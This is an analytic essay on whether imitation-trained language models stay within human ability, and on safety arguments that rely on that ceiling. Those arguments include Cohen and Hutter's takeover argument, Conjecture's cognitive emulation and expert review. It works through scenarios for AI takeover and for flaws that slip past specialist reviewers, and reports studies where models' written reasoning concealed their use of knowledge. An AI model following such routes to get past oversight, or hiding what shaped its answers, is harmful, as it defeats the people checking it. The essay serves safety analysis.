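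Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for the lead on the Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

At least one employee could do each of these tasks better than any model, so the per-task bound held on all of them. This result is slightly weaker evidence for the bound than it seems, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably. Epoch drops tasks once models master them, so the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail.

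These results don't show that the per-person bound holds after all, because the staff standard again comes from different people. The designer who made the better chart might not be able to plan the pilot experiment. To test the per-person bound, Epoch would have to give one employee all the tasks and grade that person in the same way.

The Remote Labor Index has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, which The Decoder reports came from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best agent, built on Claude Fable 5, a success rate of 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched. Professionals did better on the other 84% of projects.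 But the projects span 23 kinds of work, and if each kind had the same number of projects, a freelancer who could deliver professional work in three of them would complete only 13%. The best agent may therefore already match professional work on more of these projects than most individual freelancers could.

Definitions of human-level AI often combine the abilities of many people in a similar way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that equals most experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to meeting this definition, though still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A system that met it could be worse than the best expert in every field and still be good at far more kinds of work than any one person.

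### Proofs that nobody had found

In 2026, language models clearly exceeded the per-task bound in mathematics. No human has solved an open problem, so a system that solves one without help has beaten the best human at that task. In October 2026 Anthropic posted a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

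The discovery exceeds the bound set by everyone alive, not just the one set by the people in the training data. But it isn't evidence that imitation alone can do so, because the leading models of 2026 also learned from reward. Reward works unusually well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Imitation presumably gave the model most of its knowledge of the field, but it is unknown how much of the discovery the model could have made with that knowledge alone. Finding out would require testing a base model on equally difficult problems.

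### Pretending to know less

A model could exceed the per-person bound and still answer as one particular person would, including that person's mistakes. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents or pupils depend on this ability, but they have found that models often lack it.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher et al., 2022) reproduced a wisdom-of-crowds experiment, in which people estimate quantities and the average of their varied guesses is close to the truth. Larger and more aligned models simulated people whose individual answers were inhumanly accurate, an effect the paper calls "hyper-accuracy distortion".

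Children are hard to simulate for the same reason. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, with a reminder that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 68.7% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing got 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the children's than any model's was. More capable models tended to be worse imitators. Restricting how much of the text a model could use when answering narrowed the gap, but this imposed a limit from outside rather than getting the model to imitate one.

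A model told to be ignorant of something can also write as if it were, while its answers still reflect what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of the gap in performance between them.

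The later events were probably not just harder to predict. On the same questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier. The two models did about equally well on events that neither had read about. The written reasoning gave almost no sign of the problem, since in more than 98% of cases it did not mention anything after the cutoff. Models trained by reward to reason at length mentioned later events least and had the largest gaps.

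*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in survey answers. The study paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones whose names looked similar, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb", and told each simulated respondent that it had never heard of the item. When asked directly, the respondents never claimed to know the real items, but they rated those with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated real household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower than the invented ones. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because the invented names may not be perfect substitutes and the study had no ratings from real people who knew nothing about the items.

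Some current models can keep a character ignorant, at least in simple cases. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, however, Zhang (2026) tested 11 models with public weights and found that they often failed to do so. In each scene, a character is present while others speak, but can't hear them or doesn't know the language. The model playing the character sees the full text. On average, replies used the hidden information more often than guessing would produce, by 67 percentage points for a foreign language and 72 for speech out of earshot. Most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive, so they had the information needed to play the part.

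Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used information their characters couldn't have. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved from 26 points to 3 on the foreign-language scenes when Zhang allowed it more reasoning. But changes to the prompt's layout and wording, which shouldn't matter, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of using such information from 0 to 21 points. Withholding one overheard sentence is also much easier than answering a whole exam as a ten-year-old would.

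Researchers disagree about the cause. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its reasoning even when it plays a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) also points to training that makes general-purpose models helpful and accurate. If that training is the main cause, imitation isn't the problem, because training on text alone pushes a model to reproduce a child's errors when it continues a child's essay.

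Aher and colleagues' finding that more aligned models did worse fits this explanation. Size also seems to matter, though. Zhang found that, within one family of models, the use of hidden foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in a larger one. The 2026 experiments used models with further training, so they can't show whether a large base model would stay within one person's limits if its prompt were a long sample of that person's writing.

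## The safety argument from what no human has done

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take control of the world and then cause or allow human extinction. Most of their paper answers objections. The argument itself takes a paragraph and has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
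2. Very few humans who did gain such control would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They add that anyone who disagrees should defend every step of the opposing story very carefully, because training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a separate objection, that an imitator might acquire a planning process with its own goals.

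The argument covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think that agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term threaten humanity, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. The leading models of 2026 learned from both imitation and reward, so the argument doesn't show that they are safe. In 2025 work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues argued that keeping a reward-trained model close to a purely predictive one is not a reliable safeguard.

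### Which bound the first premise needs

The first premise is about individuals. Cohen and Hutter write "no human", and in the third premise they compare the imitator with "any human". But no human has built an airliner alone, and thousands of airliners exist because for each part of the work there is somebody who can do it. The fact that no individual has done something is weak evidence that a system can't do it, if the system can do each part nearly as well as the best person at that part.

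Suppose that taking control of the world requires persuading officials, breaking into computer networks and running a supply chain. A model within the per-task bound could equal the best persuader, the best intruder and the best logistician. Nobody in history has had all three skills at that level, so there is no example of what such a person would achieve. Under the profile form of the per-person bound, some single person could match the model at all three. No such person has come close to ruling the world, so the model probably wouldn't either, at least if it worked at human speed and without copies of itself.

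Gaining total control is itself a task, so the per-task bound covers it. But the two bounds are identical on a single task, so anyone who includes total control in the list of tasks is assuming that the model is no better than one person at the whole project, which is the per-person claim.

The average form is too weak to support the argument. A model could match the best people at persuasion, intrusion and logistics, the three skills that matter here, and still have a low mean score because it was very bad at a hundred other tasks.

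Cohen and Hutter could restate the premise for groups, and it would still be true, since no empire has ever ruled everyone. But it would then compare the model with teams of people, who have coordination problems that a single model may not have.

### Two specialists and two steps

Suppose a dangerous outcome needs two steps, A and B. One person succeeds at A with probability 0.5 and at B with probability 0.001. Another succeeds at A with probability 0.001 and at B with probability 0.5. For each person, the two steps succeed or fail independently. The table compares the two people with three ways of imitating them.

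| Who acts | Success at A | Success at B | Success at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Specialist in B | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Imitator that picks one person at random and stays with them | 0.2505 | 0.2505 | 0.0005 |
| Imitator that picks a person at random at each step | 0.2505 | 0.2505 | 0.063 |
| Imitator that follows the specialist at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

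The imitator that follows the specialist never does better at a step than the best person at that step, so it stays within the per-task bound if each step counts as a task. It still produces the outcome 500 times as often as either person.

If a hundred people like these two each tried once, there would be a 95% chance that none would succeed. If they all failed, a historian could truthfully write that no human had ever done it, but that fact would poorly predict the performance of an imitator that succeeds one time in four.

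The two imitators that choose at random score the same on each step, but one completes both steps about 125 times as often as the other. A benchmark that scores steps separately can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to test a model on whole projects to find out which kind of imitator it is.

Longer projects widen the gap. With five steps, five specialists and the same probabilities, any one person succeeds about once in two trillion attempts, while an imitator that always follows the right specialist succeeds about once in 32.

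### Why a perfect imitator stays with one person

Cohen and Hutter have a good answer to this example, based on their third and fourth premises. An imitator that alternates between two specialists from step to step imitates both badly, because neither behaves that way.

Suppose that each record in the training data has one author. If author $i$ wrote a share $g_i$ of the records, a complete record with work $y_A$ on the first step and $y_B$ on the second appears with probability

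$$P(y_A, y_B) = \sum_i g_i\, f_i(y_A)\, f_i(y_B \mid y_A)$$

The same author appears in both factors. Although a perfect imitator writes one step at a time, it gives every complete record this probability because it uses the first step as evidence about the author.

With the two specialists and equal shares, the imitator succeeds at A with probability 0.2505. After a success, the author is almost certainly the specialist in A, with probability 0.998. The imitator therefore succeeds at B with probability

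$$0.998 \times 0.001 + 0.002 \times 0.5 \approx 0.002$$

and 0.2505 times 0.002 is 0.0005. The better the work on the first step, the more confidently a perfect imitator botches the second.

This holds for any outcome of a complete record, because its probability under the imitator is a weighted average of its probabilities under the individual authors. So if the imitator is perfect and each record has a single author, the limit that the first premise requires follows from good imitation, and Cohen and Hutter don't have to assume it separately.

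Whether training produces this behaviour in practice depends on what people have written down. Suppose the data contain many records in which someone did A well and then attempted B. A model that switched to the specialist in B would assign success a probability of one half, and its average penalty on that step would be about 0.69, compared with about 0.014 for a model that stayed with the same author. Training would therefore strongly favour staying.

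But people mostly write about what they know, which is why skill selection works so well and also why the training data rarely show specialists failing outside their fields. Few chemists, for example, have left a record of a good synthesis followed by a badly drafted lease. Where no such records exist, a model that switches to a lawyer's skill for the lease and one that keeps imitating the chemist receive the same penalty, so training doesn't favor either.

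Abreu and colleagues' two-hop experiment had this gap by design, since the model never saw a demonstrator answer incorrectly outside its own area. The model succeeded on questions that crossed areas, which shows that imitation training alone can produce switching, at least in a small model with artificial demonstrators.

### What makes real systems switch

The simplest cause is a fresh prompt. If an operator asks for step A in one conversation and step B in another, the second conversation contains no evidence about who did step A. Most text about B comes from people who know B, so even a perfect imitator would answer each request roughly as the relevant specialist would, and the success rate would be close to 0.25. Software that runs a language model as an agent often splits projects this way, which removes the protection that comes from imitating whole records.

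Unusual prompts can have a similar effect. A document that is half expert law and half expert chemistry fits no single author well. A perfect imitator would still reach a definite conclusion about who wrote it, perhaps an exceptional polymath or two people working together. A real model has seen few such documents and has to extrapolate. It may well rely on the topic of the current sentence, which was useful throughout training, rather than on the limits of the person who wrote the previous page, which were useful much less often.

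Some training text directly rewards switching between specialists, because more than one person wrote it. A scientific paper may have a chemist's methods section and a statistician's analysis, and an encyclopedia article or a large program may have hundreds of contributors. The formula with one author in both factors is wrong for such text, and a perfect imitator should switch specialists partway through.

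Low temperature can have a still larger effect. Suppose each step has 1,000 possible actions, only one of them right, and people guess at random outside their own field. Their 0.001 success rate there is then pure chance. After a success at A, a perfect imitator gives the right action at B a probability of about 0.002 and each wrong action about 0.001. At a temperature of 1, it almost always fails. At a temperature near zero, it picks the most probable action, which is the right one at both A and B, so it completes both steps every time, even though it has learned exactly the probabilities that Cohen and Hutter's argument requires.

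A real model is unlikely to learn the difference between 0.001 and 0.002 that precisely. If the specialist in A tends to make one particular mistake at B, low temperature also makes the imitator repeat that mistake every time, so the outcome never happens. The example shows only that a perfect imitator may stop being safe when developers change how they sample from it.

### Stories about a superintelligence

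Cohen and Hutter answer an objection drawn from a short story by Gwern Branwen. In their reconstruction, an imitator of human text comes to treat its recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as it expects such stories to go, and because the AI in the story takes over the world, the imitator does too.

They reply that this is unlikely unless someone sets it up on purpose, as the makers of ChaosGPT did when they gave a language-model agent the goal of destroying humanity. Even then, the imitator would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and would at best describe the strategy in outline. Even if the character's actions were connected to the internet while a novelist typed them, the character wouldn't take over the real world.

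Like the first premise, this reply depends on what one person can do. A novelist fakes the technical passages, where a security engineer would write code that runs and a logistician would write orders that a supplier could fill. An imitator that copies only the novelist will fake them too, but one that copies a different specialist for each subject could write passages that all work in practice, even though no single author could have written them all.

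The reply is still stronger than the first premise in one respect, because the training data for fiction do show people writing outside their expertise. Many novelists write about computers and biology without knowing much about them, so training penalises a model that writes the hacking scene too well. This protection weakens when the prompt no longer looks like fiction, for example when an agent's software takes a line from the story and sends a separate request for the code.

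The plan may also include a task that no human can do. Besides working code and working orders, it needs a strategy for controlling humanity. If no human can devise such a strategy even in outline, the per-task bound is enough to stop an imitator, however many specialists it can draw on. Cohen and Hutter don't say which part of the plan is beyond human authors. If it is the combination of skills rather than the strategy, their reply needs the per-person bound.

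### A theorem about unlikely events

The idea that an imitator won't do things its demonstrator would almost never do also has a mathematical version. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that learns while it acts and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action when it is unsure.

The imitator starts with a list $\Pi$ of candidate policies for the demonstrator and a prior weight $w(\pi)$ for each, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At every step, it ranks the candidates by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives.

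Suppose there are two serious candidates. One gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and the other gives each action 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.4, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. It asks more often when the candidates' probabilities differ more.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where the imitator picked the features of restaurants for three clients. A client would quit if it found strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched its tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies. No client quit in any of the 20 runs, each 32,768 steps long. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations.

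The theorem concerns a bad event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. Let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let $E$ be the event that the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$ always remains among the serious candidates. The probability that $B$ and $E$ both happen when the imitator acts is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s_\alpha}{27\,p} - 3 \ln\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3} s_\alpha^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

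where

$$s_\alpha = |\mathcal{A}|\, \alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, so does the limit.

The result depends on four conditions. The true policy must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The situation must be "fair", meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds differently to an action because the imitator chose it. $E$ may fail with probability up to $\alpha / w(\pi^d)$, so the developer must set $\alpha$ well below $w(\pi^d)$, which they can only estimate. The demonstrator must also be available to answer.

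The limit falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. For the two-step outcome with $p = 0.0005$, it is above 1 for every choice of $\alpha$, so it rules nothing out. With two actions, two steps, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true policy and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit drops to 1% only when $p$ is about 1 in $10^{25{,}000}$. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the work, Cohen wrote that much tighter limits should be possible.

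For very short sequences, the design of the imitator gives a better limit than the theorem. While $E$ holds, the true policy is one of the serious candidates, so the lowest probability that any of them gives an action is never above the demonstrator's own. The imitator may also ask for help, and then the demonstrator chooses. Each action is therefore at most twice as probable as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. A two-step outcome is at most four times as probable, so a probability of 0.0005 becomes at most 0.002. But the factor doubles with every step and passes a billion after 30, so longer sequences need something like the theorem.

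In a reply to the announcement, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the number of questions the imitator might have to ask. He imagined $N$ candidates, only one of them right, and $N$ decisions. On each decision at least one wrong candidate disagrees with the right one, and on one unknown decision all the wrong candidates agree on a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is the prior weight on the true policy, and Christiano thought this weight was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen agreed that the number could grow at least that fast in the worst case, but expected ordinary data to eliminate most wrong candidates quickly.

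### Who the demonstrator is

Even with a much tighter limit, the theorem wouldn't favour either reading of the human ceiling. It compares the imitator with $\pi^d$, which can be any policy on the list. If $\pi^d$ is the policy of the specialist in A, the two-step outcome has a probability of 0.0005 under $\pi^d$ and stays rare under the imitator. If $\pi^d$ is the policy of an office where the specialist in A handles A and the specialist in B handles B, that probability is 0.25. Four times that is 1, so the imitator may bring the outcome about every time without violating any limit. The safety that the theorem guarantees therefore depends on who the demonstrator is.

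Cohen had already proposed using a group of people as the demonstrator. In the 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, he suggested putting the group in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other material, and recording what they typed. A developer would train a model to imitate the whole group, then run many copies at much faster than human speed. Cohen asked whether enough of these imitators could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and thought the plan seemed fairly safe.

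A household that includes both specialists can do both steps, so a perfect imitation of it can too. In the discussion that followed, Cohen described a version with many households, in which a label on each record tells the model whom to imitate. The model would pick one household and keep acting like it for a while. This would prevent switching between households, and the per-person bound would be most likely to hold if each household had only one person. But the model would also lose most of the breadth that makes a model trained on everybody's writing useful.

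The post is also hard to reconcile with the first premise of the later argument. The post considers whether imitators could police the whole world, which no human has ever done. If they could, their safety has to depend on how they would use that control, rather than on the fact that no human has gained it.

Cohen's replies to commenters do rely on motives and incentives. He argued that small errors in copying human values are unlikely to end the world, since a model that represented a person as wholly indifferent to human life would be wildly inaccurate. He also thought operators could use ordinary rewards to keep contented imitators well behaved. One commenter answered that people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unfamiliar circumstances. The commenter also expected that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would take more data and computing power than a dangerous AI of another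 kind, so the dangerous AI might arrive first.

### The premise about motives

The strongest part of Cohen and Hutter's case is the second premise, that very few humans would accept extinction, which does not depend on a limit on the model's ability. A model could be better than everyone at everything and still refuse to kill anyone, if it had learned both what people can do and what they are willing to do.

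The first premise supports the safety argument less than it might seem. When Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Matthew Barnett replied that nobody has gained total control because nobody has been able to. History therefore contains no evidence of what a person would do with that much power. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but this was because he doubted that imitation would make them powerful enough to be dangerous. He thought it unwise to rely on that weakness in the long run.

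Grilo answered that most people wouldn't seek such power even if they could, because extra wealth soon stops making them happier, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett disagreed, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, if they could get and spend it. Both were fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause extinction. That seems right, and it is enough to support the second premise, but not the broader hope that an imitator wouldn't seek power.

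The premise assumes that the imitator behaves like one coherent person. A person's unwillingness to cause extinction protects others only if that person understands where the work is leading. A chemist who plans a synthesis and an engineer who automates the equipment may each be doing routine work. If a model does the first step as the chemist would and the second as the engineer would, it may never imitate anyone who considers the result.

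To add motives to the two-step example, suppose that only 1 person in 1,000 would take a step that visibly leads to extinction. If the purpose is visible at both steps, even an imitator that follows the specialist each time succeeds with probability $(0.5 \times 0.001)^2$, or one in four million. If it is visible at only one step, the probability is 0.00025, still lower than for either person acting without scruples. If it is visible at neither, the probability is 0.25. Human motives can therefore protect against an imitator that switches between people, as long as the project's purpose is visible in at least one step.

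*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a later defence of imitation, similarly requires the model to keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods, which the post calls nontrivial. During a long project, a model has many chances to stop acting as the person would and to lose track of the project's purpose.

Geoffrey Miller, another participant in the forum discussion, objected that some people do want extinction, or at least mass death, and that somebody could train a model to imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups couldn't afford to train the most powerful models, and that few people who call for human extinction would be willing to cause it themselves.

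An extremist may not need to train anything, however. A model trained on everyone's writing is also trained on extremists' writing, and a prompt in an extremist's voice is evidence that an extremist wrote it. Suppose this person is entirely willing but has only a 0.001 chance of success at each step. Acting alone, they succeed once in a million attempts, and so does an imitator that copies both their aims and their incompetence. An imitator that keeps their aims but performs each step as well as a specialist would succeed one time in four. The per-person bound rules out that combination because it requires one person to have all the skills, and very few people have both the skills and the wish to use them that way.

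## Safety arguments from familiar human limits and from expert checking

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on the profile form of the per-person bound, under which a single person could match the model at everything. Other safety arguments also assume that a system stays within human ability, but not all of them depend on that bound.

### The argument from familiarity

People have long experience of living with other people. They know roughly how a dishonest accountant or a careless surgeon does harm, and they have audits, licences and courts to limit it. This suggests a safety argument with three premises:

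1. Existing laws and institutions keep the harm that people do within tolerable limits.
2. They can do this partly because there are limits to what a person can do.
3. The AI system has the same limits.

If all three are true, the same laws and institutions should contain the system about as well as they contain people.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is a detailed version of this argument. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022, wanted to build systems whose abilities developers could predict and limit. These systems would reason as people do, so a system that was good at chess would be good at it for the same reasons a person is. The reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as developers had accounted for everything happening underneath. Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for computation that works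 without anyone knowing how, and it wanted developers to use as little of it as possible and to keep track of where they used it.

Conjecture claims only that people know the range in which human thinking works tolerably well, not that people are safe by nature. It argues that ordinary regulation will fail for a much more capable AI because the law takes human limits for granted, and nobody can ensure that such an AI stays within them.

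A language model trained by imitation wouldn't count as a cognitive emulation, because it is one large network that nobody fully understands. But the third premise is the same human ceiling that people attribute to imitators, and it can be read in the same two ways.

### The swap test

Conjecture also offers a test for any scheme that involves people. Developers should be able to replace those people with emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves.

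Model A, which scores slightly below the lawyer, the chemist and the programmer in their own fields, fails this test. For example, a vault might have three locks, where the first opens for anyone who scores at least 88 on a legal problem, the second for 84 in chemistry and the third for 93 in programming. Each of the three employees can open only one lock, so none of them can open the vault alone. If Model A replaces any one of them, it can open all three locks.

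The same construction works against every model that breaks the profile form. Breaking it means that, for each person, there is at least one task on which the model does better:

$$\forall i\ \exists t:\ s_i(t) < m(t)$$

If no single person matches the model on every task, the model can open a vault with one lock per task, where each lock requires the model's own score, but no person can. Conjecture's test covers any scheme, including this one, so only a system that satisfies the profile form can pass the test. If the profile form holds, then whenever the system can open such a vault, some person can too, and a careful owner already has to plan for that person.

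Real institutions have similar protections, often unplanned. Suppose one employee enters a company's payments and another runs the servers that log them. To steal money unnoticed, the bookkeeper would have to alter the logs, or the server administrator would have to forge plausible accounts. The company is safer because few people have both skills, and it loses that protection if a system that has both takes over either job.

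*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of dependence is everywhere. Institutions developed mostly through long trial and error, so their stability depends on human limits that nobody has noticed. In the post's example, protests against an authoritarian government usually start small and grow as people communicate, which gives the police time to suppress them. Systems that could coordinate much faster might make such governments far less stable. That could be good, but it would also make people's political intuitions unreliable. The post allows that emulations might still disrupt society less than other advanced AI would.

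### Speed, copies and motives

The same post raises the question of whether a system is still at human level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours, or answers every email at once. The answer depends on how much time the task allows. A fast system may do no better than a lawyer at reviewing a lease within a day, but if the limit is ten seconds, the lawyer scores close to zero and the system probably exceeds even the per-task bound. Developers would have to slow the system down for the familiarity argument to apply.

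They would also have to limit the number of copies. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that running a single human-level system at human speed achieves little more than hiring someone would. A thousand of them at a thousand times the speed would be a completely different system, doing a million hours of work every hour, or about 500 working years. Each copy could satisfy the profile form even if the thousand together far exceeded it.

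Institutions also depend on what people want. A bookkeeper who could hide a theft may still not steal, for fear of prison. Conjecture acknowledges in a footnote that social and legal systems rely on emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints as well as limited ability. But it expects developers to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, which would make the system easier to direct at new tasks. This seems to conflict with the swap test. A system with a bookkeeper's skills and no fear of prison isn't a safe replacement for a bookkeeper, and limiting its abilities can't fix that.

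Some readers doubted the first premise too. The researcher Wei Dai replied that people don't know how to build safe institutions even from humans, and pointed to the companies racing to develop AI. Another commenter answered that food companies don't knowingly and routinely poison their customers, and that both food and medicine have improved greatly since Victorian times. This is a fair defence of institutions in general, but Dai's example is still a problem for the argument, because the people running AI companies are all within human limits and that doesn't rule out a disaster.

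Another commenter thought the proposal could become law because it is simple to state: an AI "can't do anything that you couldn't pay an employee to do". This rule is ambiguous in the same way as the human ceiling. If the employee can be a different person for each task, the law would allow a system that could do every job in a company. If the employee has to be one person, the law would probably ban most current language models.

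### What Conjecture went on to build

Conjecture's later designs fit the per-task reading better. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes libraries of "human-level AI macros" and a larger system, supervised by a person, that can build a component for any human-level task. Each component might do no more than one person could, but the whole library would have the skills of every profession it covered, as Model A does.

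Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, make breadth an explicit aim. They call adding tasks of similar difficulty "horizontal scaling" and adding harder tasks "vertical scaling". Horizontal scaling can take a system further and further past the per-person bound without exceeding the per-task bound. Leahy and Alfour consider it extremely powerful even with the language models of 2024.

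Leahy and Alfour also see that developers could lose track of what the whole system can do. They discuss Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs that can call earlier ones. They see this as a way to extend a system's abilities while keeping it under control, because people can read the programs. People would review the code before it runs, monitor it as it runs and study the record afterwards.

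By the end of 2024, Conjecture had released Tactics, a platform for building software with language models, and an early version of its own programming language, CTAC. Cognitive emulation was the last of five phases in the roadmap, though some work on it had already begun. The roadmap postponed any full account of what human cognition is or how to reproduce it.

Three readers had earlier asked, in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, how anyone would forecast what an emulation might later learn to do. They noted that even a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain wouldn't necessarily reveal what that person could do at thirty. Someone promised in reply to publish a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a commenter later asked whether it was still planned. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. None of its publications described here reports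 a system that passed the swap test.

### The argument from checking

Reviewing a system's programs is a different kind of protection from limiting its abilities. It works if people can judge what the system produces, even when no one person could have produced all of it. Applied to an imitator, the argument has three premises:

1. For each of the system's outputs, there is an expert who could have produced it.
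2. An expert who could have produced a piece of work can tell whether it is sound.
3. Nobody acts on an output until such an expert has approved it.

The first premise is close to the per-task bound. It allows a different expert for each output, so a company can send Model A's leases to the lawyer and its syntheses to the chemist, even though neither could review the other's share.

The match is inexact because the bound applies to scores, which are usually averages. A model could do worse than the lawyer overall and still occasionally write a clause that the lawyer couldn't have written. The lawyer can make the check safe again by rejecting anything they don't understand, but this means rejecting some good work.

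This argument applies well to work within one field. When Epoch AI's staff graded models' attempts at tasks from the staff's own jobs, they knew what a good result looked like because they produced such results themselves.

The reviewer has to come from the right field. The GPQA results suggest that one clever generalist with a search engine can't replace a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer as reviewers.

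### Flaws that lie between fields

Suppose Model A designs a synthesis and the software that controls the equipment. The reaction becomes dangerous unless it is cooled within 30 seconds of a rise in temperature, but the software reads the temperature only once a minute. The chemist approves the synthesis because it includes an instruction to cool the mixture promptly, and the programmer approves the code because it matches its description. To see the danger, somebody has to know both numbers and realise that the software may detect the rise too late.

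In this example, an expert could have produced each part, but whether the whole design is sound depends on two fields at once. If the whole design counts as one task, it is a cross-expertise task, so the per-task bound on the parts doesn't guarantee that any single person could have produced it or can check it.

The problem grows quickly with the number of fields, because $n$ fields have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Three fields have 3 pairs and ten fields have 45. Suppose that a design has a 10% chance of a flaw in each field and a 10% chance of a flaw between each pair, all independent. Specialists find and fix 90% of the flaws in their own fields, but a panel of them finds only 30% of the flaws between fields. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two kinds of flaw add up:

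| Fields | Pairs | Chance that a flaw within a field remains | Chance that any flaw remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 22% |
| 10 | 45 | 10% | 97% |

Human teams face the same difficulty and still build reactors and airliners, but they find many of these flaws while they are working. A programmer who doesn't know how quickly the software should respond has to ask the chemist. A model with both kinds of knowledge can write both parts without that conversation, and the panel sees only the finished design. The panel can ask the same questions afterwards, but only if someone thinks of them.

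A developer can recover some of the lost protection by having the model state what each part requires of the others. For example, if the model states that the software must respond within 30 seconds, the chemist can confirm that requirement from the chemistry and the programmer can compare it with the code. Neither needs to know the other's field. This works only for requirements that the model lists, and it may leave out the most dangerous ones.

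### Producing good work and spotting bad work

The second premise can fail even within one field, because it requires people who can produce good work to notice when similar work is bad. They may not notice, even though checking is often easier than doing, as Cunningham's point about ratings suggests.

Luo and colleagues' BrainBench experiment gives a reason to doubt expert checking. Most of the participants were neuroscience researchers, yet they often failed to tell a real abstract from an altered one. They saw only the abstracts, and a reviewer with the full paper and the data would probably do better. But the participants knew that one of the two versions was false, while a reviewer normally sees one version and doesn't know whether it contains an error.

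An imitator may also make the mistakes its reviewers are likely to miss. Suppose lawyers get 10% of legal questions wrong. If these errors are random slips, an exact imitator also gets 10% wrong, and a lawyer who reviews its answers catches nine-tenths of the errors, leaving 1% of the answers wrong. If all lawyers share the same mistaken beliefs about 10% of the questions, the reviewer approves every wrong answer, and 10% stay wrong. Sampling at low temperature removes random slips but keeps shared mistakes, which are the errors the reviewer is worst at finding. A reviewer would also miss shared mistakes in another lawyer's work, so this is no worse than the current situation, but review adds less safety than the premise suggests.

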